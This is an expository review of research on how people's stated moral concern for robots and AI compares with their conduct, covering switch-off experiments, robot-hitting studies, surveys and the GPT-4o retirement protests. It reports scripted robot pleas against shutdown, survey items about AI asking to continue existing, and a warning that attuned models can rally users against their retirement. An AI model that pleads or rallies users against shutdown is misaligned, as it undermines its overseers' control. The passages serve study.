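# The Gap Between Stated Moral Concern and Behavior Toward Robots and AI

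## Stated concern, conduct and the gap between them

Psychologists and human-robot interaction researchers study how people treat robots, voice assistants and chatbots, and how people say these should be treated. People's behavior often doesn't match what they say. In one experiment, the small humanoid robot Nao begged participants not to switch it off, and some who called it a mere machine left it running. In another, people who said they did not want to hurt a robot picked up a mallet when the experimenter asked them to.

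Stated concern is what a person says, in a survey or interview, about whether and how much a machine's treatment matters morally. Conduct is what a person observably does to a machine, such as pressing a switch, swinging a mallet or typing an insult. A hypothetical choice, an answer to "what would you do?" in an imagined case, falls between the two. It should not be counted as conduct, because a person can approve of an act, expect to do it, and still not do it. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a handbook chapter (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021), describes an experiment in which some participants agreed to give money to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical but declined when the money was real. Their attitudes toward giving were no less favorable than those of the people who agreed both times.

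The attitude-behavior gap is a mismatch between stated attitudes and conduct, and with machines it can run in either direction. The participants who left Nao on treated it better than their words suggested, while those who picked up the mallet treated a robot worse. The causes may differ. Someone who thinks a robot feels nothing may still hold back out of pity, politeness or uncertainty about what will happen next, while someone who would rather leave the robot alone may act because of an experimenter's authority.

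### Why psychologists expect such gaps

Social psychologists found both kinds of gap long before anyone studied how people treat robots. In the early 1930s, at a time of strong anti-Chinese prejudice, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded how hotels and restaurants received them. Only one of the 251 turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the same places and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. His 1934 report became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another.

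LaPiere's study is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Ajzen and colleagues credit the psychologist Ronald Dillehay with the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had stood at the desk. The letter also asked about a whole category of people, whereas the clerks had met two particular travelers accompanied by an American professor. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, dispute the usual lesson drawn from the study. They argue that LaPiere found a discrepancy between what a questionnaire measures and people's true attitudes, which they define as tendencies to act in a certain way, and that he mainly wanted to warn against trusting the questionnaire. Their reading matters for research on machines because it leaves open which of the two measures should count as a person's "real" view.

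Later studies measured attitudes and behavior in the same people. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating, then let them score their own tests, and found virtually no correlation between the attitude and the cheating. In 1965 Lawrence Linn asked female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with an African American man for use in improving race relations. Students who said no went on to sign very few releases, but only about half of those who had said they were highly willing followed through.

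By the late 1960s there were at least 45 such studies, which Allan Wicker reviewed in 1969. He concluded that correlations between attitudes and overt behavior were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero." (A correlation of 0 means that attitudes don't help predict behavior, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.) He also doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide both their words and their actions. His review was a serious blow to a field that had once defined itself as the study of attitudes.

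Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that words and deeds express the same disposition but differ in difficulty. This could explain why LaPiere's hoteliers behaved better than they wrote and Linn's students behaved worse than they promised. Refusing a polite couple face to face is harder than refusing them by letter, so a moderately prejudiced innkeeper refuses only by letter. On this view the inconsistency is only apparent, because the two situations set different thresholds for acting on the same disposition. The idea also applies easily to machines. People may find it hard to ignore a machine's plea even if they think it is empty, or to refuse an experimenter even if they dislike what the experimenter wants.

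The evidence for Campbell's account is mixed. If he were right, the people who pledged money in the hypothetical case but kept it in the real one would have had moderate attitudes toward giving, but they did not. Studies that rank 50 environmental behaviors by difficulty have supported his account more. Ajzen and colleagues consider the question unsettled, but are clear that Campbell's hypothesis cannot explain every case.

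### Measuring the attitude toward the act

The most lasting reply to Wicker concerns measurement. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and behaviors by four elements: action, target, context and time. Reviewing the available research, they found strong relations between attitude and behavior only where the two measures matched closely on at least the target and the action. This became the principle of compatibility, which states that an attitude predicts a behavior best when researchers measure both for the same action, target, context and time.

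Most of the studies in Wicker's review compared a broad attitude, for example toward African Americans, with one narrow act, such as whether a participant signed a petition after seeing a Black person sign it. Researchers studying robots can easily make the same mistake. The statement "Robots deserve moral consideration" specifies a target but no action, context or time. Pressing the off switch on a particular Nao robot in a laboratory, a few seconds after it has begged to stay on and while an experimenter waits for the result, is specific in all four respects. Someone could sincerely hold the general view and not think it applies to the switch, perhaps because turning a machine off does it no lasting harm.

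The difference is large where researchers have tested it directly. In a 1995 meta-analysis, Stephen Kraus combined eight studies that varied compatibility and held the rest constant. Attitudes toward the specific behavior correlated with that behavior at .54, compared with .13 for general attitudes toward the object.

General attitudes predict overall behavior better than they predict single acts. Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious acts they performed. Attitudes toward religion typically predicted any single act poorly, but they correlated at .61 to .71 with the total. A person who thinks well of religion may give money, or may instead give time or organize the church picnic. By the same reasoning, a single laboratory session is a poor test of whether concern for machines guides how someone treats them over time. Few experiments on robots observe more than one or two acts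 per person.

### What a typical correlation means for one person

Meta-analyses since the 1990s have found stronger correlations between attitudes and behavior than Wicker did. Ajzen and colleagues list average correlations of .36 in two analyses, .39 and .47 in two others, and .51 in one that covered only attitudes toward new and unfamiliar objects. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises these values, in one case from .47 to .79. The averages also include many studies that measured attitudes toward the specific behavior, unlike most of those Wicker reviewed. In research on race and ethnicity, where investigators still tend to compare broad attitudes with specific acts, questionnaire measures correlate with behavior at only about .19.

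In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 say that harming a robot is wrong, 50 say it is not, and 50 of the 100 later harm one. With a correlation of .36 between stated view and conduct, 34 of the 50 who object spare the robot and 16 harm it, while 34 of the other 50 harm it and 16 spare it. Guessing each person's conduct from their stated view would be right 68 times in 100, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. When both measures split evenly, the share of right guesses is (1 + r)/2, so Kraus's figure of .13 for general attitudes gives 56 or 57 right guesses in 100, and his .54 for compatible attitudes gives 77.

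The figure of 68 correct guesses in 100 is somewhat high. If .36 is the correlation between two finely graded scales with bell-shaped distributions, and the researcher splits each scale in half only afterward, the number of correct guesses falls to about 62. The problem is greater when most participants behave the same way. If 90 of 100 participants do as the experimenter asks, someone who guesses that everyone will obey is right 90 times without any questionnaire.

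The correlation between stated concern and behavior also doesn't measure the size of the gap between them. If every participant disapproves of hitting a robot and every participant hits it, the gap is very wide, but the correlation is undefined because participants don't differ in either attitude or behavior. If everyone acts a little worse than they say they would, but the most concerned participants are still the gentlest, the correlation is high despite the gap.

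Some of the conditions that weaken the link between attitudes and behavior are common in research on machines. Attitudes that come from direct experience predict behavior better than second-hand ones. In one experiment with intellectual puzzles, the correlations were .51 and .54 for people who had tried the puzzles, and .22 and .20 for people who had only seen descriptions and solved examples. Most people who answer survey questions about social robots have probably never spent an hour with one. Social pressure to perform an act also lowers the correlation, and participants are under some social pressure when an experimenter hands them a mallet to hit a robot with.

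### Acting socially toward machines and denying it

In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass claimed that people apply social rules to computers and other media as they do to people, often without noticing. In one experiment from this line of work, participants completed a session with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer were more generous than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people soften a judgment when they have to give it face to face.

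In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Youngme Moon noted that such participants, who were experienced computer users, afterward denied that a computer called for politeness or that they had shown it any. Because the participants did not believe that the computer had feelings to hurt, Nass and Moon rejected the simplest explanation, anthropomorphism (attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human). They proposed instead that cues such as language and turn-taking trigger well-practiced social habits, which people follow without considering what they are dealing with.

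If people treat machines socially out of habit, gentle treatment of a machine is not evidence of hidden moral concern. Someone who leaves a robot on because it said "please" may simply be in the habit of granting requests. Social habits do not always favor the machine, either. In experiments on this idea, participants also applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices. The experiments used desktop computers of the 1990s, so how far the claim extends to a robot that pleads, or to a chatbot that can converse for hours, needs separate testing.

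### What people now say about machines

Much of what people say about how machines should be treated depends on the mental capacities they think machines have. Psychologists call attributing such capacities mind perception, and usually divide the capacities into experience (feeling) and agency (planning and acting). The division comes from a survey in which Heather Gray and colleagues asked people about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot, a dead person and God. Respondents credited the robot with moderate agency and about as much experience as the dead person.

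Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, updated this work using real products. They recruited 975 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity, and showed each person 13 entities from a set of 26. Fourteen of the 26 were AI systems, and the others ranged from a plate and a rock to a chimpanzee and an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, then rated it on scales from 0 to 100. Ratings of the capacity for pleasure and pain did not differ significantly between ChatGPT and the rock. The highest-rated AI, a robotic puppy named Jennie, averaged about 17, compared with 97 for the adult human.

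Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. They combined the answers into a measure of what psychologists call moral patiency. This is close to moral standing, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, so that one can be wronged. Every AI system scored above the rock, which scored 12, and below the ant. Among the AIs, the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at 18, and Jennie highest, at 36. Perceived experience predicted these scores more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did. Still, people rated the machines higher on moral concern than on the capacity to feel. Perhaps some were thinking of the vacuum cleaner's owner, or of the character of a person who would kick a robotic puppy.

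We cannot infer from a low score for moral standing which treatments people would permit. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured this more directly. Its 589 respondents, a US sample representative by sex, age and political affiliation, rated uses and treatments of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Of the 100 items, 20 described ways of treating AI systems themselves. Respondents also ticked which of five qualities, including risky, dishonest and unnatural, applied to each item.

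| Treatment | Mean acceptability (1–7) | Ticked "risky" | Ticked "dishonest" | Ticked "unnatural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Apologizing to an AI for confusing instructions | 5.25 | 8% | 8% | 46% |
| An organization shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 | 29% | 17% | 38% |
| Deleting an AI companion that professes feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 15% | 14% | 54% |
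| Overloading an AI assistant with impossible requests to see if it breaks | 3.16 | 49% | 36% | 32% |
| Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant | 2.82 | 20% | 28% | 45% |
| Forcing an AI past its safety parameters, with possible damage to the system | 1.61 | 93% | 62% | 42% |
| Feeding an AI false training data to make its results biased | 1.50 | 57% | 95% | 34% |

Thanking an assistant was rated the most acceptable of the 100 acts. Shutting down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing averaged 5.24, well on the acceptable side of the scale. Deleting the pleading companion was also rated acceptable, but by a smaller margin. Being rude to a voice assistant every day fell clearly on the unacceptable side, so on average it was judged worse than ending a system against its expressed wish.

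Eriksson and colleagues call it a paradox that the public extends courtesy to AI but withholds any right to exist. The survey's design is a reason for caution, however. Each respondent rated either personal or organizational items, so nobody rated both thanking an assistant (personal) and shutting down the system that claims to be conscious (organizational). Each respondent also saw only 12 items, so each average is based on about 70 ratings. Differences between items accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in ratings across all 100 items. We can therefore infer rather little about what any one person thinks from an average of 5.24.

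It is also unclear how much these ratings reflect concern for the machine. The two treatments that respondents condemned most, false training data and forcing a system past its safety limits, could easily injure people. The list of qualities did not include cruelty or the AI's suffering. A respondent who objects to insulting a voice assistant may think the habit is bad for the person doing it or for children who overhear. If so, they can consistently approve of politeness toward an AI and still feel free to delete it.

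Such answers may also change as people become familiar with a machine. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing just three short prompts and its replies. Their own participants, like most people who answer such surveys, judged each machine from a photograph and two sentences.

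## Switching off a robot that asks to stay on

Participants in two laboratory experiments, unlike survey respondents, spent eight to ten minutes with a robot and then had the chance to switch it off. In most cases, the robot had first pleaded with them not to. Turning off a device is ordinary and leaves no visible damage, so people who hesitate or leave it on are probably responding to how the robot behaved or to what they think the experimenter wants.

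### When the experimenter gives an instruction

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used the iCat, a 38 cm tall robot from Philips Research with a cat's face that can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Participants first read on an instruction sheet that they would play a game with the robot to help develop its personality and would then have to switch it off, which would erase its memory and personality forever.

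Each participant then sat alone with the iCat and played Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden combination of colors, on a laptop for eight minutes. The robot was on the player's side and suggested colors. Participants were in four groups, depending on whether the robot's suggestions were good or poor and whether it asked kindly to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. An experimenter in another room controlled everything the iCat did. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, in which participants take the robot to be acting by itself.

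After the game, the experimenter told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The iCat immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The switch was a dial. Turning it slowed the robot's speech, and turning it back sped it up again. Bartneck and colleagues modeled this on the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut shuts down the computer HAL.

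All 38 participants in the analysis switched the iCat off. Their hesitation time, measured from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached the off position, averaged 34.5 seconds when the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither.

The sample was small. Forty-nine people took part, most of them connected with Eindhoven University of Technology. Bartneck and colleagues excluded seven because a software fault had given them the same puzzle several times, and another four for irregularities, including one person who switched the robot off before being told to. Only eight people remained in the group with the intelligent, agreeable iCat, and their times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. The effect of intelligence only just reached statistical significance (p = .048), while the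 effect of agreeableness was somewhat clearer (p = .015).

Bartneck and colleagues took the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. They reasoned that participants would want to repay a robot's help by sparing it only if they thought being switched off was bad for it. But they don't report asking participants whether the iCat seemed alive, so the delay is the only evidence. Enjoyment of the game probably doesn't explain the delay, since participants preferred playing with the unintelligent robot. Curiosity about what an intelligent robot would say next is harder to rule out. The design also can't isolate the effect of the plea or of reading that the erasure was permanent, because every participant experienced both.

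In a radio report published by KAZU (2013), Bartneck described participants arguing with the iCat. They apologized to it and explained that they had to switch it off, but "then they still wouldn't do it." One woman announced that she would switch the robot off but didn't do so right away. All of these participants eventually switched it off.

It is unclear how free participants felt to refuse. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes an observing scientist who forced them to turn the machine off. In the 2007 paper's milder account, the experimenter had left the room and did not press anyone who delayed. Participants could have left the iCat on, but the instruction sheet had told them they would have to switch it off, and none of them treated this as optional.

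### When switching off is optional

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let participants choose whether to switch a robot off and varied whether it objected. They told participants that the study was testing a new algorithm to improve the interaction skills of Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter introduced Nao, explained a few of its functions and mentioned the on/off button in passing, so that nobody would guess its importance.

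The experimenter then left, supposedly to check that the session's data were reaching a high-performance computer one floor up, and claimed to be unable to see or hear what happened. In fact, the experimenter sat in a separate room and selected Nao's scripted replies. Participants rang a bell whenever they finished a task and received further instructions over a loudspeaker. They knew cameras were filming but believed the cameras were there to catch the robot's mistakes.

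The conversation had two parts of about five minutes each. Participants first worked with Nao to plan a week, picking an activity such as swimming or a concert for each day and showing the robot the matching card. Nao then asked them to choose between pairs of options, such as pizza or pasta. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about itself, telling participants who preferred pizza that it had once eaten "a pizza as big as me." In the functional version, it replied, "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue."

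After both tasks, the experimenter said through the loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao stayed silent with about half of the participants. With the others, it called out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again."

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left Nao on (30.2%), compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it (2.4%). The difference is about 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 13 to 42. Because people were randomly assigned to hear the plea or not, we can be fairly confident that it caused the difference. The size of the effect is much less certain. The plea might persuade as few as one extra person in eight to leave the robot on, or as many as two in five.

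Friendliness had less effect than the plea. Whether Nao had chatted about itself or only processed answers made no significant difference to the decision. Among people who heard no plea, at most one of those who had the social conversation left it on. If a few minutes of humanlike conversation were enough to make switching the robot off feel wrong, more of them should have left it on.

Most people who heard the plea, 30 of the 43, tried to switch Nao off anyway. This agrees with Eriksson and colleagues' survey, in which respondents on average rated it acceptable to shut down an AI that asks to continue. But the survey doesn't show that the other 13 treated Nao better than their own views required, because its respondents were different people answering a question about a different machine.

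All the iCat participants switched the robot off, even though they believed this would erase it forever. Nearly a third of those who heard Nao's plea left it on, though they had not been told that switching it off would do anything permanent. The most obvious explanation is perhaps that Bartneck and colleagues told participants to switch the robot off, while Horstmann and colleagues let them choose. The two experiments also differed in the robot, the task and the content of the plea, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

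The option to switch Nao off sounded like a request to some people. Participants rated the sentence about switching off at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice). Some may therefore have switched Nao off to oblige the experimenter, just as others may have left it on to oblige the robot.

### The reasons people gave

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 participants who left Nao on to explain their decision in writing, and some gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three pointed out that they had a free choice. Two wondered whether Nao would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good human does not want to make "anything or anyone" experience fear.

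The computer users Nass and Moon questioned denied that they had been polite to a machine or had any reason to be, but most of the people who left Nao on readily gave pity or respect for its wishes as their reason. Their answers are the study's best evidence that something like moral concern affected conduct. But participants wrote their explanations after the decision, when pity may have seemed a better reason to give than confusion. The paper also reports reasons only for people who left the robot on, and some of the 30 who switched it off despite the plea may have felt just as sorry for it.

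Horstmann and colleagues describe no question about what people owe to a robot. The closest was a slider on which participants afterward rated their scruples about switching Nao off. The average was 39 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 101 (very big ones), with a wide spread. Horstmann and colleagues don't report whether people who left Nao on scored higher than the others, or whether any of them also thought of it as a mere machine.

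### What hesitation and attitudes add

Participants who tried to switch Nao off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not. Horstmann and colleagues started timing only after the plea ended, so the difference does not include time spent listening to it. Nearly all of the difference came from people who had the functional conversation.

| Robot | What the participant experienced | Mean hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
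|---|---|---|---|
| iCat | Plea from an intelligent, agreeable robot | 34.5 | 23.1 |
| iCat | Plea from an unintelligent, agreeable robot | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| iCat | Plea from an intelligent, disagreeable robot | 15.3 | 8.9 |
| iCat | Plea from an unintelligent, disagreeable robot | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Nao | Functional conversation, plea | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Nao | Social conversation, plea | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Nao | Social conversation, no plea | 5.1 | 2.2 |
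| Nao | Functional conversation, no plea | 4.3 | 2.5 |

(The times for the two robots are not directly comparable, because the iCat's plea counted toward hesitation and Nao's did not.)

Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would hesitate longest over a robot that had been friendly and then begged. Their explanation is that people needed time to make sense of the plea, because Nao had only recorded their answers until then and suddenly expressed fear. If so, the longest delays reflect puzzlement more than sympathy.

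Their findings on stress seem to fit this explanation. Participants liked Nao better after the social conversation, and those who liked it better reported more stress after the decision. Liking had no detectable effect on how long they took. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an impression that Nao had a will of its own caused the delay. They collected ratings of how alive the robot seemed, which might have tested this, but analyzed only the likeability ratings.

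The comparison also has statistical weaknesses. The average of 14.4 seconds comes from about 14 people, and the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a few very long delays probably pulled it up. The comparison omits everyone who left Nao on, nearly all of whom had heard the plea, so the groups being compared are no longer the ones that were randomly assigned.

Horstmann and colleagues also gave participants the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), a 14-item questionnaire on unease and hostility toward robots. The plea slowed people with less negative attitudes (one standard deviation below the average score) but had no detectable effect on people with more negative attitudes (one standard deviation above it).

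This is weak evidence that moral concern predicts how people treat a robot. One NARS item reads "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot," and someone can agree with that and still think it wrong to frighten a robot, while someone else may feel at ease with robots because they see them as household appliances. The principle of compatibility also implies that a general attitude like this should be a poor predictor of a single act.

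The analysis also concerned how quickly people acted, not whether they spared the robot. Taking NARS scores into account in this way explained only an additional 6% of the variation in hesitation time (p = .034). People who are keen on technology showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant (p = .077). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea fascinated them. Fascination could equally explain why people with a better opinion of robots were slower.

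Of the 85 participants, 96.5% were students, many of them on technical courses. Horstmann and colleagues published their full data, so others can check whether NARS scores differ between the 13 people who left Nao on after its plea and the 30 who switched it off. With only 13 people in one group, the comparison would probably detect only a strong relation.

### Judging someone else who ignores a plea

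In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), children watched an adult override a robot's objections. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot that the researchers controlled by the Wizard of Oz method. Robovie greeted each child by name, showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game.

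During Robovie's turn, a second experimenter came in and said it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it wanted to finish the game. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared of being alone in the dark closet.

In the 50-minute interview that followed, 54% of the children objected to what the experimenter had done to Robovie. The share was 57% among 9-year-olds, 70% among 12-year-olds and 37% among 15-year-olds. Of all the children, 98% said it would be wrong to do the same to a person, and none objected to putting a broom in the closet. The children were judging someone else's act, so their answers don't show how they would treat a robot themselves.

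Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning. A child had to object, still object even if the setting was a country where people put robots in closets all the time, and give a reason such as fairness or harm. Only 31% of the children passed for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person.

The children's other answers depended a good deal on the question. 60% said Robovie had feelings, and 88% agreed with its complaint that it had not had enough chances to guess. Yet only 14% said a person could not own Robovie, and 11% said a person could not sell it. Kahn and colleagues then described an Earth with no people, where aliens find robots like Robovie. In this story, 63% said it was not all right for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79% said it was not all right to crush it for recycling.

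The rise from 11% to 63% on selling may be partly due to wording. "Can a person sell Robovie?" could be about what owners are entitled to do, while "Is it all right?" is about right and wrong. But the rise also suggests that many children who felt that Robovie should not be mistreated did not object to people treating it as property. Adults who approve of courtesy toward an AI and also of shutting it down may be thinking similarly.

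Almost none of the children spoke up for Robovie. At most 4% said anything while the experimenter was putting it away, and the remarks Kahn and colleagues coded include exclamations such as "Woah!" The other children were not necessarily indifferent, since an adult was in charge and the scene was short. The researchers also did not stage the scene with a human playmate, so we don't know how many children would have spoken up for a person.

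In the same session, Robovie complimented each child on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange, and 58% of the children did not correct it. When the interviewer asked these children why, 37% said that they had wanted to be polite or that the situation had felt awkward. One said they had only just met Robovie and didn't want to embarrass it.

### Protests at the retirement of GPT-4o

Some people spend much longer than 15 minutes with a machine before someone switches it off. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. The retirement set off a larger wave of protest.

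The protesters were asking a company not to withdraw a model, rather than deciding how to treat one themselves, so their posts are closer to stated concern than to behavior. Unlike survey respondents, though, many had a personal stake in the outcome, which makes it harder to tell whether they objected because of what retirement does to the model or because of what they would lose.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it, for instance for work, and 6% did both. The sample came from only 381 accounts on X, and the ten most active wrote 28% of the posts.

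Most of the posts that Lai quotes on this theme describe the writer's own loss. One user regretted not getting to say goodbye to the chatbot, and another wrote, "I lost my digital friend." The writer of the post that gave the paper its title asks OpenAI not to "kill" the model, but the reason given, that no other model still feels human, is a reason for wanting to keep using it. The comments that *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) selected from Japanese and English speakers are similar. A Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost bond, and an English-speaking user said the removal "feels like losing a companion."

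Lai concludes that long-term users attribute "a kind of moral standing to the agent itself," but the coding doesn't show this. None of its ten categories, which include companionship, loneliness and productivity, covers concern about what retirement would mean for GPT-4o. A few of the posts Lai selected come closer to such concern. One reads, "We all want to live. Find a place for everyone!" Another asks people not to hate GPT-5, since OpenAI's greed isn't its fault. We can't tell from Lai's figures how common such posts were.

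We also can't infer much from the language of death. People talk about killing a television series without thinking it can suffer, and OpenAI had encouraged this language by asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief arising from attachment, and cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. On this view, the protests are better evidence of the effects of using GPT-4o than of any belief that it could be wronged.

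The larger study by Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way the model conversed, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two reasons. All four reasons concern what users would lose or what OpenAI owed them.

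Concern for the model itself would most likely appear among the demands that Wu calls "Rights and Welfare." This category contains 3,371 posts, or 12% of those that made a demand and 6% of all posts clear enough to classify. But it covers claims about the rights and welfare of humans, users and AI, as well as demands that society respect long-term relationships between people and AI. In 41% of these posts, the writer also cited trust or a relationship as a reason.

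Wu quotes no individual posts, to protect users' privacy, so readers cannot separate the claims about AI from those about people. Concern for the model may also exceed 6%, because someone who wanted GPT-4o saved for its own sake might have only demanded its return, and the software would have counted that as a demand for access. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons for reliability, on a sample of 200 posts, but has not yet checked the sorting of demands.

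Grief and concern can go together, but they should lead to somewhat different demands. Someone who only misses GPT-4o should be satisfied once they can use it again, or use something that feels the same. Someone worried about the model should also care whether OpenAI keeps its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) when nobody is allowed to run it, and should object to the retirement of models they never liked. Wu found that 976 posts, 3.5% of those with a demand, called for long-term preservation or independent use. Their proposals include fixed versions, open weights and copies that people could run on their own computers, all of which would preserve the model but also let its users keep talking to it.

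## Hitting or destroying a robot when told to

In three other experiments, an experimenter handed people a hammer or a mallet and told them to hit a robot. In two of them, the robots were cheap toys, and participants did hit them. The third used Pepper, a humanoid robot too expensive to break, so the researchers stopped participants once they had stood up to hit it and then asked what they had been thinking.

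### Killing a toy robot with a hammer

In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) tested whether people are more reluctant to destroy a robot that behaves intelligently. They gave 25 industrial design students in Eindhoven a Crawling Microbug, a small robot that drives toward light. For 14 students, both of the robot's light sensors were at full sensitivity, and it followed a flashlight easily. For the other 11, one sensor was at its minimum, and the robot drove around more or less at random.

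The experimenter said the study was testing genetic algorithms, programs that improve through selection over many generations, and that a computer was judging the robot's behavior through cameras. Each student played with the robot for three minutes. A laptop then sounded an alarm, and the verdict was always that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter handed over a hammer and told the student to kill the robot immediately, before it could pass on its genes. The robot counted as dead once it stopped moving and its lights went out. If students hesitated or asked questions, the experimenter told them that killing the robot was absolutely necessary for the study. Three refusals in a row would have ended the session.

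Nobody seems to have refused. Bartneck and colleagues report no refusals, and their damage table includes all 25 robots. Seventeen had lost at least one piece or were almost completely destroyed, six had a cracked shell, and two had little more than scratches.

On average, students hit the randomly driving robot 9.6 times and the light-following robot 3.4 times (p = .045). They also rated the light-following robot more intelligent (3.6 versus 2.5 on a seven-point scale). The two versions broke into 6.9 and 4.9 pieces on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

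The students had to keep hitting the robot until it was dead, so the number of blows depended on how hard and how accurately they struck. On the videos, Bartneck and colleagues saw some students deliver a single strong blow, which may have been a "mercy kill," and others strike with gradually increasing force, perhaps to do no more damage than necessary. A considerate student might therefore strike few times or many, so the smaller number of blows is not a reliable sign of restraint. Women struck more often than men but broke the robot into fewer pieces, and Bartneck and colleagues suspected this was because they were less used to handling a hammer.

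The ratings may also be biased, because students gave them after destroying the robot, and someone who has just hit a robot a dozen times has a motive to think it was stupid. Bartneck and colleagues also acknowledge that the more capable robot may have seemed more expensive. Their rule for working out which version a student had received, based on the blows and pieces, was right in 19 of the 25 cases (76%), which they compare with a chance level of 50%. However, guessing "intelligent" every time would have been right in 14 cases (56%), and they seem to have tested the rule on the same students they derived it from.

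Several students objected in words. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," another called the robot innocent, and a third exclaimed, "This is inhumane!" *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a typical exchange. The student asks why, is told about the genes, says okay and hesitates. The experimenter repeats that it is necessary, and the student hits the robot until it is dead.

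Almost all the students whose videos were usable giggled or laughed during this last phase. Bartneck and colleagues thought they were relieving tension, like some participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an experimenter told people to give another person electric shocks. They may also have laughed because it is funny to be solemnly ordered to kill a toy before it can reproduce. Few videos were usable because, according to Bartneck and Hu, a camera fault recorded two thirds of the participants without sound. The fault also made it impossible to measure how long anyone had hesitated.

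### A toy robot named Frank

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) measured people's hesitation to strike a robot in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and showed each of them a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, which either moved around or stayed still. The experimenter then placed the robot on a magnet to hold it in position, handed the participant a mallet that had been out of sight, and told them to strike the robot.

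About a third of the participants received no further information about the robot. Another third read a short text introducing it as Frank, who was friendly and easily distracted. He liked to play, and his favorite color was red. The experimenter then told them to strike "Frank." The rest read a story without a name or a personality, about an "object" that had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since.

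People waited an average of 3.5 seconds before striking if they had read no story, 5.4 seconds if they had read about Frank, and 6.1 seconds if they had read about the unnamed object. The two stories did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that a name and personality made people hesitate longer than a history alone did. The evidence that either story mattered is fairly weak. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values just under .05. Two-tailed tests would have given values of about .09.

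Combining the two stories and separating moving from motionless robots produces a clearer result:

| | Mean hesitation with a story (seconds) | Mean hesitation without a story (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless robot | 6.45 | 2.58 |
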